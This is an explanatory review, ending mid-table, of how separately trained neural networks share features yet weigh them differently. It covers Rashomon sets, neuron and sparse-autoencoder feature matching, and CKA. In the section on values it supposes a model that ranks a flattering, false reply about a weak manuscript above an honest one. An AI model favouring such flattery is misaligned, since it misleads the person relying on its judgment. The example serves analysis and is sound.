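# Shared Representations and Divergent Decision Weightings in Independently Trained Neural Networks

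## What it means for networks to share features and weigh them differently

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable quantities, called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and changes them in small steps until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Two networks trained separately end up with different parameters, but researchers often find that they respond to many of the same properties of their inputs. Networks that encode the same properties can still give them different weights when making decisions, and an example with two variables is enough to show this. How often real networks differ in this way, and by how much, has to be measured.

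When a network receives an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. A *feature* is a property of the input that an observer can identify in the representation, often as a direction in the space of possible representations. The *read-out* is the part of the network that turns a representation into an output. *Reliance* is how much a decision changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed, and a network's *weighting* is its pattern of reliance across all the features that bear on the decision. Weighting is distinct from the parameters that engineers call "weights", so two networks with no parameter in common can have the same weighting.

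Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the meanings of "representation" across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels, from loosest to strictest. A state may carry information about something, carry it in a form that the rest of the system could use, or carry information that the system actually uses. The signal leaving the retina, for instance, contains the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process it much further before a simple decoder could identify the object. Machine learning researchers mostly use the loosest sense, in which any pattern of activity that depends on the input represents it. The definition above also uses this sense, so it leaves open whether the network uses a feature it represents.

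Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define these distinctions mathematically. A representation *encodes* a property M if knowing the representation reduces statistical uncertainty about M. A family of read-outs *decodes* M if at least one member predicts M from the representation with an error below some tolerance. A classifier *uses* M if its outputs change when an experimenter changes the value of M.

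None of these guarantees the next. Suppose M follows a standard normal distribution and the representation contains only M². The representation then gives the size of M but not its sign, so the guess that minimizes average squared error is always zero, the same as it would be without the representation. To show that a decodable feature may go unused, Su and Zhang take a representation with two independent entries, M and Z, and a classifier that returns the sign of Z. M can be decoded perfectly but has no effect on the output. Whether a feature is used therefore depends on the classifier, and comparing representations alone cannot settle it.

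The gap between encoding information and using it also appears outside constructed cases. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. The success of a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a representation, does not reliably indicate how much the property matters to the model's behaviour.

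### Three models that agree until two features conflict

Let every case have two features, *a* and *b*, each equal to +1 or −1. In the training data they always agree, and the correct answer equals their common value. Three models fit these data:

| Case | Model that computes *a* | Model that computes *b* | Model that computes (*a* + *b*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
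| Training: *a* = −1, *b* = −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| New: *a* = 1, *b* = −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

All three score perfectly on the training set and on any test set from the same source, since *a* and *b* coincide there too. On the new case, one gives +1, one gives −1 and one gives 0.

The three models could differ only in the last step, the read-out. Each could have a layer that encodes both *a* and *b* exactly, so a probe would recover either feature from any of the models, and a similarity measure would score the layers as identical.

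These three models are also only examples. Any model of the form *pa* + *qb* fits the training data as long as *p* + *q* = 1, which is one equation in two unknowns. Its output on the new case is *p* − *q*, which can be any number. For example, *p* = 3 and *q* = −2 fit the training data perfectly and give 5. More data of the same kind would not determine *p* and *q*, because it would only repeat the same equation.

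If the network is trained by gradient descent, its random starting values determine its output on the new case. Gradient descent adjusts each coefficient according to its effect on the error. Because *a* and *b* are equal in every training case, *p* and *q* always receive the same adjustment, so the difference between them, which is the output on the new case, stays at its starting value. A penalty on large coefficients, which engineers often add, would pull *p* and *q* together. Networks with many layers have more complicated dynamics, but for linear ones there is a general proof that similar representations and identical functions do not always occur together.

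### Why reliance has to be measured on the decision

A network's coefficients alone don't show how heavily it weighs a feature, because they also depend on the scale of the feature in the hidden layer. The averaging model multiplies *a* by ½. A second network could hold 2*a* in its hidden layer instead and multiply that entry by ¼ in its read-out. The two networks would give the same output on every input, because the doubled scale cancels the halved coefficient. Someone who compared only their coefficients would wrongly conclude that the second relied on *a* half as much.

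A parameter's position is no better a guide than its size. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that, in a common type of language model layer, shuffling the hidden units doesn't change the layer's output for any input if the parameters that read those units are shuffled the same way. So the twelfth unit of one network has no special connection with the twelfth unit of another.

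Measuring the change in the decision avoids both problems. When *a* flips from +1 to −1 and *b* stays at +1, the output changes by 2 in the *a* model, by 0 in the *b* model, and by 1 in both the averaging model and its rescaled copy. When *b* flips instead, the changes are 0, 2 and 1. Written as pairs, the weightings are (2, 0) for the *a* model, (0, 2) for the *b* model, and (1, 1) for the averaging model and its copy.

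A closely related measure in statistics is *model reliance*. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it as a model's average error when a feature is scrambled, meaning that its value is taken from another, randomly chosen case, divided by the model's ordinary average error. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference to the average error. The paper also allows a version that subtracts the two errors instead, which the example needs because its ordinary error is zero. With squared error, scrambling *a* raises the *a* model's average error by 2 and the averaging model's by 0.5, and leaves the *b* model's unchanged. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) collects a model's reliance on each feature into a reliance vector, which is the formal counterpart of a weighting.

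Model reliance counts errors, so it requires an answer key. Many questions about values have no key that everyone accepts, but we can still measure whether the decision changes. Fisher and colleagues mention work by Datta and others that does this by counting changed predictions, whether or not the error changes.

Some other procedures look similar but measure something else. One is to delete a feature, retrain and compare the scores. As Fisher and colleagues point out, this compares two models and so does not measure how much either relies on the feature. In the example, retraining without *a* would yield a perfect model based on *b*, so *a* would appear dispensable even though the *a* model depends on nothing else. Another is to scramble *a* only among values that are plausible given *b*. But *b* completely determines *a* in the training data, so *a* would never change and all three models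 would show a reliance of zero. To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to test them on cases that break the link between *a* and *b*, which are unlike any in the training data. This is hard to do cleanly with real images or sentences, because changing one feature tends to change others.

### Rashomon sets and underspecification

The idea that very different models can be equally good is usually named after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses report the same facts but tell different stories about them. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Breiman (2001) imagined choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear equation, which can be done in about 140,000 ways, and gave three possible equations with errors within 1 percent of one another. No variable appears in all three, and only variable 8 appears in two, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the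 other. These coefficients can be compared fairly because an input variable has the same scale in both equations. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting parameters each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Fisher and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. Let F be the class of candidate models, L the loss (the measure of error), Z a randomly drawn case and E the average over such cases. The *Rashomon set* with tolerance ε is

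R(ε) = { f ∈ F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε }

where f_ref is a reference model, ideally the best in the class. Since the best model is usually unknown, an analyst may fix another reference in advance, and the resulting set will always contain the one built around the best model. Fisher and colleagues then ask for the lowest and highest reliance on a feature anywhere in the set. If the lowest value is high, every good model must depend on the feature; if the highest is low, none depends on it much. In the example, with ε = 0 and coefficients that may not be negative, reliance on *a* (measured by the change in the decision) runs from 0 to 2, so a perfect score reveals very little about it.

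For neural networks, no one can list the whole set. Most experimenters instead train a pool of networks and keep those whose accuracy lies within ε of the pool's best, as Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) do in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. Such a pool contains only models that one training procedure reaches, so it probably understates how much good models can differ. Membership also depends on which tests are used, so Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, define the set by a list of metrics, each with its own tolerance. For example, if the test included one more labelled case with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1 and required an exact answer on it, at most one of the three models above would remain in the set.

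*Underspecification* describes the same situation in terms of the training procedure. The training data and test scores are consistent with many models that behave differently on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, such as *p* + *q* = 1.

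They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, which they call structural. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If the ink carries information that the rest of the image doesn't, the best-scoring model has to use it, and every training run will reproduce the defect. With underspecification, identically trained models score the same on the ordinary test but differently on a test that probes the feature in question. A drop shared by all the models would point to a structural problem instead.

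### Different predictions and different grounds

Researchers use *multiplicity* as a general term for differences among equally good models, and Apicella and colleagues distinguish three kinds. *Solution-space multiplicity* means that many near-optimal models exist. *Predictive multiplicity* means that these models give different predictions for the same input. *Decision-basis multiplicity* means that they give the same prediction based on different evidence. More of one kind does not necessarily mean more of the others. In their experiments, the training settings that produced the most near-optimal models often produced the least disagreement.

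Models with similar accuracy can disagree on many predictions. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. One model that was 1 percent less accurate than the best gave conflicting predictions for more than 17 percent of the people, and for 44 percent the prediction depended on which model of that quality was chosen. They also proved that the share of training cases on which a competing model disagrees with the baseline is at most the extra error the competing model is allowed plus twice the baseline's error rate.

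When the baseline makes no errors and the tolerance is zero, that limit on disagreement is also zero. The *a* and *b* models are in this case, so they cannot disagree on the training data, yet they rely on different features. High accuracy therefore limits the disagreement a developer can observe in the training data, but not how much the features behind the models' decisions can differ.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, use the term procedural multiplicity for equally accurate models that differ in how they reach their predictions. They cite two credit-scoring models that make identical predictions on every data point, although the explanation for one points to gender and the explanation for the other to income and tax payments. They also note that two models with different decision boundaries must disagree on some possible input, even if the available data contain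 no such input. This is why the example relies on the conflict case. Different explanations alone are weaker evidence than different predictions. Apicella and colleagues compare attribution maps, which score how relevant each part of the input is to a prediction, but caution that two dissimilar maps do not prove two different causal mechanisms.

### How independent the networks are

"Independently trained" can describe pairs of networks that support quite different conclusions. The most closely related pairs are two *fine-tunings* of one *base model*, made by training a network on a large body of data and then training two copies of it further, separately. Both copies inherit the base model's representation. Zhu and colleagues do not count such a pair as independent, because they require the two networks' random starting parameters to have been drawn separately. They require nothing else,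 so two networks that learned from the same data can still be independent. Their test compares parameters and activations, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs they examined. One of the fine-tuned models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens (word fragments) beyond its base model's training.

The next grade keeps the data and the design and changes only the *seed*, the random number that fixes a run's starting parameters, its data order or both. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides language models of this kind from 45 new training runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) studied 278 small models and found that the seed of the original training mattered more than the seed of the fine-tuning. The grade after this one covers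 networks with different training data, and the one after that covers networks with a different architecture, the layout of layers and connections.

Models from separate companies may be less independent than they seem. Ganesh and colleagues argue that developers make many choices by convention, such as which popular model or standard setting to adopt, and that these shared conventions make their models behave alike.

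The more independent two networks are, the more surprising it is that they share features and the less surprising it is that they weigh them differently. If two models fine-tuned from the same base model share features, inheritance explains it, but a difference in their weightings is striking because so little else about them differs. If the networks have different training data and architectures, a difference in weighting may have an ordinary cause. For example, *b* may have been less reliable in one of the two datasets, in which case relying on it less was correct.

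### What "values" means

A system's *values* here are how it ranks considerations when they conflict. This definition describes the system's decisions and does not imply that it cares about anything. Suppose *a* is the honesty of a reply, *b* is its kindness, and nearly all the good replies in the training data are both honest and kind. A user then asks for an opinion on a weak manuscript, and the candidate replies are a frank one that will hurt and a flattering one that is false. The *a* model ranks the frank reply higher, the *b* model ranks the flattering one higher, and the averaging model rates them equally. All three may detect honesty and kindness with the same accuracy. Conflicts also vary in degree, since a small unkindness may be set against a serious lie, so knowing which consideration a system ranks first would not be enough to predict every choice. Prediction also requires knowing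 how much weight the system gives each consideration and how that weighting shifts with the size of what is at stake on each side.

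## Matching single neurons and sparse autoencoder features across networks

The most direct way to look for shared features is to compare individual neurons across two networks. A *neuron*, or unit, is one entry in a layer's representation. If a neuron in one network and a neuron in another respond strongly to the same inputs, they probably encode the same feature. Researchers have found close matches for some neurons and none for many others. One reason is that networks can spread one feature over many neurons, so comparing single neurons can miss it.

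### Pairing neurons by correlation

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random starting parameters. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent. Each network began with five convolutional layers, in which every unit responds to one small pattern wherever it appears in the image. The researchers recorded how strongly each unit responded across the validation images, then correlated each unit's responses with those of every unit in the same layer of another network. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit that always responds twice as strongly as its counterpart still has a correlation of 1 with it.

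Li and colleagues turned these correlations into pairs in two ways. In a *semi-matching*, each unit of the first network is paired with the most correlated unit of the second, and several units may share a partner. In a *bipartite matching*, each unit has its own partner, and an algorithm chooses the set of pairs with the largest total correlation. For most first-layer units, the two methods chose the same partner, so a one-to-one match was possible. Where they disagreed, the partner from the bipartite matching was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen if, for example, one network uses six units to cover the variety of human faces and the other uses five, which leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner.

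Many units had no good partner under either method. In the first layer, 17 percent had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37 percent in the second layer, 63 percent in the third and 92 percent in the fourth, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth. A correlation of 0.5 is a low threshold, since it means one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. The poor matches were not caused by using correlation as the measure. When the researchers switched to mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

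A unit without a partner may still correspond to a group of units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most coefficients to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units in the two networks therefore covered similar *subspaces*, the sets of all activity patterns that can be made by combining a few basic directions, but the networks divided those subspaces among their units differently. In the third, fourth and fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed there or the fitting had failed.

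Five years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a much broader hypothesis called *universality*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." By a circuit they meant a set of features and the connections between them. They presented universality as one of three speculative claims and called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen a few low-level detectors, such as units that respond to curves at a particular angle, in several image-classifier designs and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They suspected that universality was true, but did not know whether these detectors were typical.

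Olah and colleagues also saw a weakness in the earlier matching work. A unit that detects fur and a unit that detects a dog's whole body would respond to many of the same photographs, so they could correlate strongly while encoding different things. They wanted researchers to establish first what a feature responds to, then show that the same feature recurs in other networks, and finally show that the same connections lead into and out of it.

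In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in language models. They used replications of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, trained on the same data from five different random seeds. They deliberately chose the conditions most favourable to finding the same neurons in different models. They computed the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens of text.

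Some correlation would appear even if individual neurons meant nothing, because the layers as a whole carry similar information. To subtract it, the researchers mixed the neurons of each layer together at random and measured how well a neuron matched the best of these mixtures. The *excess correlation* of neuron *i* is

excess(*i*) = average over the other models of [ best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture ]

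They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, acknowledging that the threshold was arbitrary. Of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 qualified. The share was 4.16 percent in the small GPT-2 and 1.26 percent in Pythia 160M, another small language model.

The few universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Eighteen letters of the alphabet each had a neuron that responded mainly to that letter and to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded when the previous token contained a comma, or when the text was medical. The universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected if each represents a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a language model does.

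### Superposition

Olah and colleagues had already described a mechanism that could explain the missing matches. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer had no dedicated car neuron, and the car feature was instead spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer neuron. They called this *superposition*. The general hypothesis is that networks encode more features than they have neurons by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons, with the patterns overlapping.

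In the simplest mathematical version, *z* is a list of *n* feature values, *y* is a list of *m* neuron activations with *m* smaller than *n*, and *y* = *Az* for some table of coefficients *A*. Two networks can have the same features *z* but different tables *A*, in which case their neurons will not match.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much disagreement to expect, assuming that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If one network gives a feature its own neuron while the other mixes that feature equally with two more, the best correlation between the two neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With *n* features in the mixture it is 1/√*n*, which is 0.5 for four features. Both networks may instead mix two features per neuron but group them differently, with one pairing features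 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and the other pairing 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each neuron then shares one feature with its best match, and the correlation is again 0.5. Under the thresholds Li and Gurnee used, neither network would appear to have the other's features.

Different seeds do produce different arrangements, at least in very small networks. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of such networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even when they considered only the features that both networks in a pair had kept, almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network with a matching score of 0.5 or more.

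The same problem affects scores that compare whole layers instead of single neurons, among them centered kernel alignment (CKA). Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, prove that for uncorrelated features and many inputs, the linear version of CKA approaches

Tr(*G*ₐ*G*ᵦ) / √( Tr(*G*ₐ²) Tr(*G*ᵦ²) )

where *G* = *A*ᵀ*A* lists how much each pair of features overlaps in a network's neurons, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. The feature values *z* have dropped out of the formula, which depends only on how the two networks arrange their features. If the two arrangements are random and independent, the score is roughly *m*/*n* when *m* is much smaller than *n*. Two networks that each squeeze the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons would score about 0.1. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found pairs with identical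 features that scored lower than pairs with only some features in common, because the identical pairs were more heavily compressed.

A score of this kind can be low even when no information is missing. Compressed sensing theory guarantees that a suitable procedure can recover all the features exactly if only *k* of the *n* features are active at once, the number of neurons is at least some multiple of *k* ln(*n*/*k*), and the patterns in *A* are sufficiently distinct. For 10 active features out of 1,000, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is about 46.

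It is unclear how far this applies to real networks. Networks with similar training may arrange their features in similar ways, which would make the scores less misleading than the random case suggests. Liu and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to the same features across individuals and even species. The proofs also assume that features don't occur together, but real features do. Nobody has a list of a large network's true features to check recovered features against.

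### How a sparse autoencoder finds features, and how researchers match them

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations from one layer of a larger network and rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training starts with running the larger network on a great deal of text or many images and recording the activation *h* at the chosen layer. The SAE then computes

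*z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)
*ĥ* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ

The first line is the encoder. It converts *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one entry per dictionary feature, and the function σ sets most of those entries to zero. In the common TopK design, σ keeps only the *k* largest entries. The second line is the decoder, which produces *ĥ*, an approximation of the original activation. Each column of *W*ₔ is a direction in the larger network's activation space, and the decoder adds these directions, weighted by the entries of *z*. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder parameters to reduce the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Some designs add a penalty on the total size of *z* instead of fixing *k*. The larger network's parameters do not change, and training uses no labels for the features.

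The order of an SAE's features is as arbitrary as the order of a network's hidden units, so researchers have to pair up the features of two SAEs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every one in the other. This is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, and repeat the process with the encoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a 45-degree angle is much smaller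 than expected by chance, but the two features can still differ.

This comparison of directions works only if both SAEs take their input from the same layer of the same network, because otherwise the directions lie in different spaces. For two separate networks, researchers can instead correlate the activity of SAE features on the same inputs, as Li and colleagues did with neurons.

### Two SAEs on one network

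Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the SAE's random seed. On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, 30 percent of the features had a counterpart in the other SAE under their matching rule. On Pythia 160M, with 32,000 features, 42 percent did. The share of matched features fell with dictionary size and rose with training time. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

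The unmatched features were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer, often foreign words. A single SAE therefore probably misses many interpretable features, and Paulo and Belrose advise treating its dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses.

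*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports much lower match rates. The study examined three language models before and after *pruning*, which sets a share of a network's parameters to zero. It counted two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest counterpart and their decoder similarity was at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features matched. The rule is strict, but it ignores the encoder, so strictness alone is unlikely to explain why the rate is so far below that of Paulo and Belrose.

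The amount of training data is a more likely cause. Borobia and colleagues drew their activations from only 1.5 million tokens, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for the Pythia model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of data directly by comparing SAEs trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million, all on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Under Paulo and Belrose's two-sided rule, 2 percent of the features matched with 5 million tokens and 29 percent with 50 million. The smaller SAEs already reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the large one, so good reconstruction does not show that the features are reproducible.

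Starting SAEs from the same seed can also inflate their match rate. Paulo and Belrose warn that agreement between the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, may reflect the seed they all share. In the pruning results, 84 percent of the SAE features of Gemma 3 1B had a counterpart in an SAE for the same model after one method had removed 20 percent of its parameters, but less than 4 percent matched between two SAEs trained on the same unaltered model from different seeds. Borobia and colleagues read the gap as evidence that their measurements reflect pruning and not noise. But they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models. If both SAEs started from that seed, their shared starting parameters may account for much of the 84 percent.

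Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in a given SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them. About half of the features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

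| Study | Model | Tokens used to train the SAEs | What had to agree | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 1 billion | Decoder | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 8 billion | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 50 million, against 500 million | Encoder and decoder | 29% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 5 million, against 500 million | Encoder and decoder | 2% |
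| Borobia and colleagues | Three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters | 1.5 million | Decoder, nearest in both directions | 1.1–3.9% |

The rows differ in model, dictionary size, SAE design, data and matching rule, so they don't isolate the effect of any one of these. They do show that the share of features two SAEs have in common is not a fixed property of a language model.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each kind of feature contributed to GPT-2's predictions. They deleted groups of features from the SAE's output, put the altered reconstruction back into the model and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token. Because unstable features were active less often (at 0.18 percent of token positions, against 0.44 percent for stable ones), the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Deleting the unstable features still did only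 modest damage, while deleting the stable ones did considerably more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

Few of the unstable features' individual directions recurred in another SAE, but together they covered nearly the same subspace, so they were not simply noise. Similarly, any two different directions on a flat surface are enough to describe every point on it, so two people who choose their directions independently will describe the same surface with different arrows. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the other 80, but the features they learned for those 20 recurred across seeds only about a quarter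 of the time.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker in GPT-2. The unstable features effectively filled about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and two subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance. A simple classifier provides more persuasive evidence: after being trained to tell unstable directions from others in one SAE, it worked almost as well on SAEs with other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

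Some of the instability comes from the SAE design. An older type, which penalises the total activation instead of keeping the top *k* entries as TopK does, had only 0.3 percent unstable features at a similar level of sparsity. However, it captured 83 percent of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK. More training reduced the instability of the TopK design, but about 8 percent of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

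Stability at least distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters, hardly any features were stable. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score well, so a plausible description is weak evidence that a feature is real.

### SAEs on different networks

SAEs on two different networks may fail to match because the networks encode different features or because the SAEs divided the same features differently. Two SAEs on a single copy of Llama 3 8B agree on only 30 percent of their features, so a similarly low rate between two networks would not be evidence that the networks differ. A fair comparison needs a baseline from two SAEs on one network, with the same design, data and matching rule.

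Longon and colleagues ran the most direct test with separately trained networks. They trained two copies each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, from different seeds, then trained SAEs on each copy separately. They matched neurons between copies by correlation and did the same with SAE features. For the transformer, SAE features matched better than neurons at both depths tested. For ResNet50, they matched better in a late layer but worse in an intermediate one. In the miniature networks, where the true features are known, using SAE features raised the matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, probably because the two networks had kept few of the same features.

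These results support the idea that superposition hides agreement, though not conclusively. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might create similar features instead of uncovering them. The improvement also depended on the method of comparison. When they used linear regression, predicting one network's SAE features from the other's usually worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons. They attribute this to reconstruction errors in both SAEs. Predicting one network's neurons from the other's SAE features generally worked better than either.

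Liu and colleagues went further by comparing two differently trained networks, DINO, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions. In most of the layers they examined, SAE features from one model predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained the SAEs jointly, so each model's features had to help reconstruct both models' activations. Because this forces the SAEs towards a common dictionary, the result shows that a useful common dictionary exists, but not that two SAEs would find it independently. Related tools instead search for features that only one of two models has.

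For language models, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan and colleagues, 2024) found, as Ghosh and colleagues summarise it, that the spaces spanned by SAE features stay similar from one model to another. This result concerns the features taken together, so many individual features could still lack a counterpart, much as the unstable features of GPT-2 covered a similar subspace in every run although hardly any of them recurred. *Towards Universality* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) later looked for individual counterparts and, according to Gerasimov and colleagues, identified corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures.

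These results make it likely that separately trained networks have more in common than matching single neurons shows. They do not yet give a reliable estimate of how much the networks share, because the instability of the SAEs affects every estimate.

### From a match to reliance

A match is evidence that a feature is present in both networks, but it is weak evidence of how much either network relies on it, because reliance depends on magnitude and on the read-out. Correlation does not measure the size of a unit's activations, cosine similarity does not measure the length of a direction, and neither accounts for the read-out. Two networks can therefore match perfectly and still decide differently, like the earlier models that could share a layer encoding both *a* and *b* and differ only in the read-out.

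Correlated neurons may not even compute the same feature. In the training data of that example, *a* and *b* always agree, so a neuron that computes *a* in one network would correlate perfectly with a neuron that computes *b* in another, and a matching procedure would pair them as one feature. This is an extreme case of Olah's fur and dog detectors.

Gurnee and colleagues looked at what neurons do as well as what they respond to, using the model's parameters to estimate each neuron's direct effect on the next token. In all five versions of the medium-sized GPT-2, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens became more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that lower it became much more common at the very end. The networks therefore had similar arrangements of these neuron types across their layers, but the researchers counted types of neuron and did not compare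 how strongly two networks used the same feature.

A more direct method is *ablation*, removing a component to see how the output changes. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that setting the output of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions, especially in early layers, while removing all the other neurons changed them very little. These results and Gerasimov's deletion experiments suggest that networks tend to use the features they share.

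Borobia and colleagues found no such tendency. When they removed SAE features one at a time, the 100 that best survived pruning affected the model's output about as much as the 100 that survived worst. The results may disagree because surviving pruning is a different property from recurring across seeds. Removing single features can also miss an effect that appears when many are removed together, since other features may compensate for the loss of one.

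All three experiments also summarise effects over many neurons or features within a network, so two networks could have the same totals but different weightings. One might depend heavily on neurons that respond to medical text, and the other on neurons that respond to the previous token. To find such a difference, an experimenter would have to remove the same matched feature from both networks and compare how much each network's decisions changed.

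## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its re-tests

Researchers can compare two networks without pairing their neurons or SAE features by giving both the same inputs and checking whether they represent the same ones as similar. For example, the networks' representations agree on a set of photographs if both place dogs close together and far from trucks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is based on such comparisons, holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Several re-tests in 2026 support a much narrower claim.

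### Comparing how two networks arrange the same inputs

The comparison starts with a table of similarities for each network, called a *kernel* or Gram matrix. The entry for inputs *i* and *j* is the inner product of their representations, calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The table has one row and one column per input, so two networks yield tables of the same size even if one has more units. Reordering a network's units or rotating its representation leaves the table unchanged.

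*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a score for how alike two such tables, *K* and *L*, are. In the linear version, an analyst first centres each table so that every row and column sums to zero. For *m* inputs this means computing *K̄* = *HKH*, where *H* has 1 − 1/*m* on its diagonal and −1/*m* everywhere else. Then

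CKA = Σ *K̄*ᵢⱼ*L̄*ᵢⱼ / √( Σ *K̄*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L̄*ᵢⱼ² )

where each sum runs over all entries. The score is 1 when one centred table is a positive multiple of the other.

Take the features *a* and *b* from the earlier example, each +1 or −1, and let the inputs be their four possible combinations. Network U represents an input as (2*a*, *b*) and network V represents it as (*a*, 2*b*). Both encode both features exactly, but U spreads the inputs out mainly by *a* and V mainly by *b*. Each table has 16 entries of four types:

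| Inputs compared | Number of entries | Entry for U | Entry for V | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
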